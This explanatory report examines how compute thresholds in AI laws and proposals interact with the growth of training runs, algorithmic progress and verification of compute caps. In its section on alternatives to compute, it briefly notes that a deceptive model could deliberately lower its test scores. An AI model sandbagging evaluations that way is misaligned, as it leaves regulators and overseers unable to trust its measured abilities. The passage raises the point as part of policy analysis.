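A frontier-connected threshold is set relative to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning find that a median of 14 to 16 new models per year would exceed such a threshold from 2025 to 2028, with little change from year to year. With a fixed threshold, the number of new models above it grows each year.

The difference follows from a short formula:

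new models above the threshold = M × S(T / C_max)

Here M is the number of models released in a year, T is the threshold, C_max is the compute of the largest run, and S(x) is the share of the year's models that use at least a fraction x of that compute. Suppose the spread of models below the largest run, and therefore S, stays the same from year to year. If T is fixed and C_max grows 5x per year, T / C_max falls by a factor of five each year, and a growing share of the year's models is above the threshold. If T is instead set at a tenth of C_max, the ratio stays at 0.1 and the share doesn't change.

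The invented example from earlier had 74 models in a year. Keeping the same shares while the largest run grows gives these numbers of new models per year:

| Largest run (FLOP) | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 11 | 11 |
| 10^27 | 41 | 11 |
| 10^28 | 74 | 11 |

At 5x per year, each row comes about 17 months after the one above it. In the last row, every model in the example is above the fixed threshold, so after that the yearly number can rise only if developers make more models. The running total still grows, because each year's models add to it.

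Epoch AI projects a similar figure, the number of models trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. In its median scenario, this number grows 11 percent per year and reaches 11 in 2030, which implies about six or seven in 2025 and nine in 2028. This is roughly half of Kumar and Manning's estimate. The historical median is only three per year, although Epoch AI describes the trend as weak.

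Epoch AI's compute estimates put at least six models from 2025 in this group: Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro and several others have no estimate, so the true number could be close to either projection.

The yearly count is also less steady than the formula implies, because the record rises in jumps. Before Grok 3, the largest known training run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 3 would have raised it sevenfold, to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has compute estimates for 18 models from before Grok 3, and all 18 were above the old threshold but only five were above the new one.

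A frontier-connected threshold stays fixed until the known training-compute record is broken. If it were set at a tenth of the record, Grok 4 would have kept it at 5 × 10^25 FLOP from July 2025 until a larger run became known. Other developers can catch up in the meantime, which raises the number of models above the threshold. An undisclosed record also raises that number, because a regulator that doesn't know about the largest run will set the threshold too low.

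## How have laws and policy proposals used the trend?

The main laws that single out AI models by training compute set a fixed threshold in operations and don't include a growth rate. The trend changes which models that threshold covers.

### The thresholds and their legal status

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Largest known run when written (FLOP) | Threshold relative to that run | Who can change the figure |
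|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 | Revoked, January 2025 | 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 4.8x | Secretary of Commerce, while in force |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | In force | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 0.2x | European Commission |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | 10^26 | Rescinded, May 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 2x | Commerce Department, while it stood |
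| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 | In force | 5.0 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 0.2x | State legislature, with yearly advice |
| New York's RAISE Act (as amended, March 2026) | 10^26 | Enacted | 5.0 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 0.2x | State legislature |

The US order and California's law both used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the largest known training run grew about 24-fold between them. The threshold was almost five times the largest known run at the time of the order, and a fifth of it by the time of California's law. The law therefore covered models already on the market, whereas the order's threshold had applied only to models not yet released.

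The US order mainly required developers to tell the government about training runs above the threshold, including planned ones, and to share their security measures and safety test results. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order the month before xAI released Grok 3, the first model known to exceed 10^26 FLOP.

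Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but can argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users. The final negotiations on the text ran from June 2023 until agreement that December. For most of that time, the largest known model was GPT-4, at about twice the threshold, because Google did not announce Gemini 1.0 Ultra until December. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) still gave it as 10^25 FLOP in October 2026.

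The AI Diffusion Framework was a set of US export controls. As Kumar and Manning explain, it used 10^26 FLOP to identify "controlled models", which faced several requirements. The Commerce Department withdrew the framework before most of it took effect.

California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its compute threshold. Some of its duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York uses the same figures for compute and revenue. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

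According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend whether and how to update the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. If the 5x-per-year trend holds, the largest training run will grow fivefold between recommendations. Heim and Koessler suggested checking thresholds at least every couple of months. The largest run would grow about 1.3x in that time.

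Congress could also override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would do so for three years. If training compute keeps growing 5x per year, the largest training run will use 125 times as much compute at the end of that period as at the start.

### Which documents use the trend itself

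A law can include a FLOP figure without its drafters having consulted the trend. The EU AI Act's update clause mentions algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency, but not the growth of training runs. The executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to update the thresholds regularly but gave no rate. Both texts measure compute in FLOP, as Epoch AI does, but nobody could use them alone to calculate when training runs will cross a threshold.

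Analysts who advise on the laws have used the trend directly. Heim and Koessler plot the US and EU thresholds on a chart of training compute that grows 4x per year. Epoch AI and Kumar and Manning project how many models will pass each threshold. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, extends the curve much further, to 2042. Its chart accounts for limits on cost and hardware, and marks the levels at 1,000 and one million times GPT-4's compute.

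CNAS also estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or about 4x per year. This fits the separate estimates for methods and chips. If better methods cut the compute required 3x per year, and computing speed per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, the cost falls 3 × 1.39 = 4.2x per year. A threshold that only a few rich companies can reach today will therefore come within reach of others.

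### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Crossing a threshold should trigger notification, tests of the model's abilities and a risk assessment. The test results, not the compute figure, should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. For example, a developer might have to secure a model's parameters as a precaution, but could relax that security if the tests showed little danger.

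Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds partly because compute correlates with risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, which tends to make the model more capable. More capable models tend to pose more risk, because people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and because more people rely on them. A compute threshold is also hard to evade. With given methods, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, whereas a developer can often lower a benchmark score without making the model less useful. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler put a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million in 2024 and a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

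Other fields use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full ecological assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level.

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", because compute is only loosely related to a model's abilities, and those abilities are only loosely related to harm. Some abilities appear suddenly, and the harm a model does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore would not apply compute thresholds to problems such as biased hiring decisions or copyright infringement, which can arise with models of any size.

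They considered other measures and found them worse as a first filter. Tests of ability come too late to trigger security measures during training, and a developer or a deceptive model could deliberately lower the scores. Using effective compute would require agreement on a performance measure, and checking it could expose a company's secrets.

They recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because they thought later training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. OpenAI's o1 and o3 have since gained more from reasoning training than GPT-4.5 did from a much larger pretraining run, which weakens that argument. The EU and California both count later training, which now looks like the better choice.

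Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, which can involve a second model, toward a model's training compute. This makes the total harder to define. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed a way to classify such compute, using AlphaGo Zero and auxiliary models as case studies. AlphaGo Zero is a hard case because its total depends heavily on whether the games it played against itself count.

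### Hooker's objection

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. A threshold chosen for one year's models may therefore be a poor measure of risk for the next year's. Hooker also objects that thresholds do not account for what happens after training, when a model can become more capable by using more compute to answer.

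Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role of thresholds in existing rules. They accept that compute is a rough measure and may become a worse one, but they expect it to worsen gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust the threshold or add other tests.

The reply works well when a threshold covers a harmless model, because the tests that follow can show that the model is harmless, and the EU lets the developer contest the classification. But a dangerous model below the threshold doesn't trigger those tests. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate models on other grounds. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier model by compute alone, so they depend much more on the threshold being set correctly.

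Recent evidence favours Hooker on this point, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, were below the 10^26 threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation.

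#### How the rules treat inference

Ansari compared the EU AI Act, the US order and the UK's voluntary code for frontier AI, and found that none bases any duties on the compute a model uses to answer users. The EU does count inference that produces training data.

Ansari describes four ways of getting around the threshold, all identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and using unusually large amounts of compute at inference. Only the last requires no extra training. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take 10^24 FLOP in a model that makes many attempts or reasons at length. A rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then miss the second model, which has the same ability but used a hundredth of the training compute.

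Rules for inference would be harder to enforce than rules for training, because a large training run has one customer and lasts for months, while an AI provider handles huge numbers of short requests. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates, and none is adequate against a capable state. Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful for selecting models in advance, but that regulators need other tools for what happens afterwards.

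### Two reasons to move a threshold, in opposite directions

Suppose a legislature set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. To keep pace with the largest training run, it would have to multiply the threshold by 5 each year. To keep covering models of the same ability, it would have to divide the threshold by 3 each year, because better methods keep reducing the compute required.

| Date | To keep pace with the largest run (FLOP) | To cover the same ability (FLOP) |
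|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| October 2024 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| October 2025 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| October 2026 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

After three years, the two figures differ by a factor of more than 3,000. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose, so more accurate growth rates would not resolve the conflict. It should rise with the frontier if legislators are worried about the newest models, whose abilities nobody yet understands, but fall if they are worried about a particular danger, such as help with building a biological weapon, because the existence of larger models does not make a model with that ability any safer.

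The EU AI Act targets models with capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a group that changes over time, which means the Commission would need to raise the threshold of 10^25 FLOP as the frontier advances. That threshold is already far behind the frontier, at a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

The rate of algorithmic progress is only an upper limit on how fast a compute threshold should fall. Heim and Koessler note that society may get better at defending itself, which would make a model of a given ability less dangerous over time. Regulators may also learn that the models they cover are mostly harmless and raise the threshold. Lowering it brings in smaller developers and gives the regulator more work.

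Cheaper hardware is a weaker reason to change the threshold than the EU's update clause implies. Heim and Koessler point out that a fall in the price of computing does not affect what a 10^25 FLOP model can do. It only lets more developers afford one. That might justify raising the threshold to limit the regulatory burden, but regulators would be accepting more risk.

### Ways to keep a threshold up to date

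The simplest remedy is to write a law that raises the threshold by a fixed factor each year. Developers would know the rule in advance, and nobody would have to measure the frontier. But the schedule could easily go wrong if the growth rate changed. A threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 and rose 5x per year would have reached about 1.8 × 10^27 by December 2026. That is more than three times the largest known training run, so the law would apply to no known model while AI was improving quickly.

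A frontier-connected threshold avoids this, because it rises only when the record for training compute does. It could still be too low if developers kept record runs secret, so the rule would work better if they had to report their compute confidentially. That requirement would need its own threshold for reporting.

Both remedies tie the threshold to the size of the largest runs, so they would gradually stop covering models that were at the frontier a few years earlier. Lowering the threshold as methods improve would instead extend coverage to smaller runs, but it requires an estimate of algorithmic progress, which researchers know much less precisely than the growth of compute.

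Tests of ability address the danger more directly. Heim and Koessler worry that developers could game them, but Anthropic's Jared Kaplan thinks this depends on the test, 机器之心 reports. He argues that a company can make a model's pretraining loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for low loss, but would have to weaken its product or lie to get a worse score on a broad index of ability. His argument is convincing for general skills such as coding, but much less so for tests of whether a model can help with weapons, because few paying customers would notice if it did badly on them.

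A test of developer size is easier to apply, since companies already account for their revenue and spending. It exempts startups even when the compute threshold is low. But it also exempts small companies with dangerous models, and such companies become more likely as training gets cheaper.

### The proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes combining several of these remedies. It recommends that the US government regulate developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. The framework adds that dangerous models may take less compute to train over time, and that a threshold based on models' abilities may then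 make sense.

The company's position has changed. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, suggested a mix of thresholds for compute, cost, test results, revenue and research spending. Its example for revenue was about $100 million, a fifth of the later figure. McCandlish said Anthropic had called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53. He also said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes its training is more efficient.

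Lowering a threshold tenfold offsets about 2.1 years of algorithmic progress at 3x per year. A drop from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly offset the progress between the US order of October 2023 and late 2025. A cut of the same size would offset the progress from SB 53 to the end of 2027, when legislators would again have to decide whether to lower the threshold.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about 100 times below the leading models, at roughly 10^27 FLOP, and that the rule would burden smaller developers and help the largest. His comparison is doubtful, because the largest known run used half of 10^27 FLOP and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of it.

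Sacks made a stronger point in October, when he said that a draft bill he attributed to Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A fixed compute threshold would do that as prices fall. If the cost of computing halves every 2.1 years, the 10^25 FLOP run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost less than $1 million by the early 2030s. But under Anthropic's framework, a startup that could afford such a run would still be exempt until it had $500 million in revenue or spent $1 billion a year on research. Whether Sacks is right therefore depends mostly on whether Congress keeps this size test.

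### Caps by international agreement

Some proposals would ban training above a certain amount of compute instead of regulating it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Countries would also have to place every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so the largest unmonitored cluster would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

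The trend can be used to estimate how long governments have to negotiate a compute cap set above the current record. If training compute grows 5x per year from Grok 4, governments that want to stop the first 10^28 FLOP run have until about May 2027 to reach an agreement. A run takes months, so inspectors would have to be in place before then.

MIRI's cap works differently, because developers passed it years ago. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute. The relevant question is how long it will be before someone can build a dangerous model without exceeding the cap, and that depends on algorithmic progress. DeepSeek-V2 had already matched GPT-4's benchmark score in 2024 with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, the compute required has to fall 100-fold to reach the cap:

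ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

At 16x per year, the lowest estimate of how quickly followers catch up, the time is only 20 months. A secret project that copies known methods would be a follower, so the shorter time may be more realistic. MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better methods, which could lengthen the time.

#### What smaller frontier runs mean for verification

Inspectors can find a training run more easily if it needs a very large site. On the 5x curve, the largest run in December 2026 takes about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would occupy about 1.5 million H100s for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation. If 10^26 FLOP is enough for a frontier model, a run of the same length and utilisation would need 29,000 H100s, less than 0.2 percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Based on the figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 cluster, those chips would use about 50 megawatts, and a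 year later the run would need only a third as much power if methods improved 3x. Satellite images are much less likely to reveal a 50-megawatt site than a one-gigawatt site.

On LessWrong, backslashN started a discussion of this problem. backslashN is particularly concerned about Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances while inspectors monitored every cluster large enough to exploit them. If small clusters are enough to exploit the advances, publishing them helps projects that inspectors cannot see. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that secret projects are easier than the plan's creators assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

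Vladimir_Nesov replies that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, which could still be 10^26 FLOP or more. A secret project would normally also need far more compute for experiments than for its final run, which makes it harder to hide. But under Plan A, the project could skip many of the experiments by using published results.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI development in a way that does not depend on the size of any single training run. Each company would log everything its chips do and publish, perhaps every two weeks, the shares of its compute used for improving its models and for serving customers or other work. An outside auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company that slows down cuts the share for improving its models from 66 percent to 20 percent.

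Dean and Larsen's proposal covers experiments and reinforcement learning, which a cap on single training runs can miss. They say the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a company could mislabel its work or use chips elsewhere, but extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. They suggest that companies start by including the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires. The audits would cover only companies that take part, so an international agreement would still need a way to find chips held by companies that don't.
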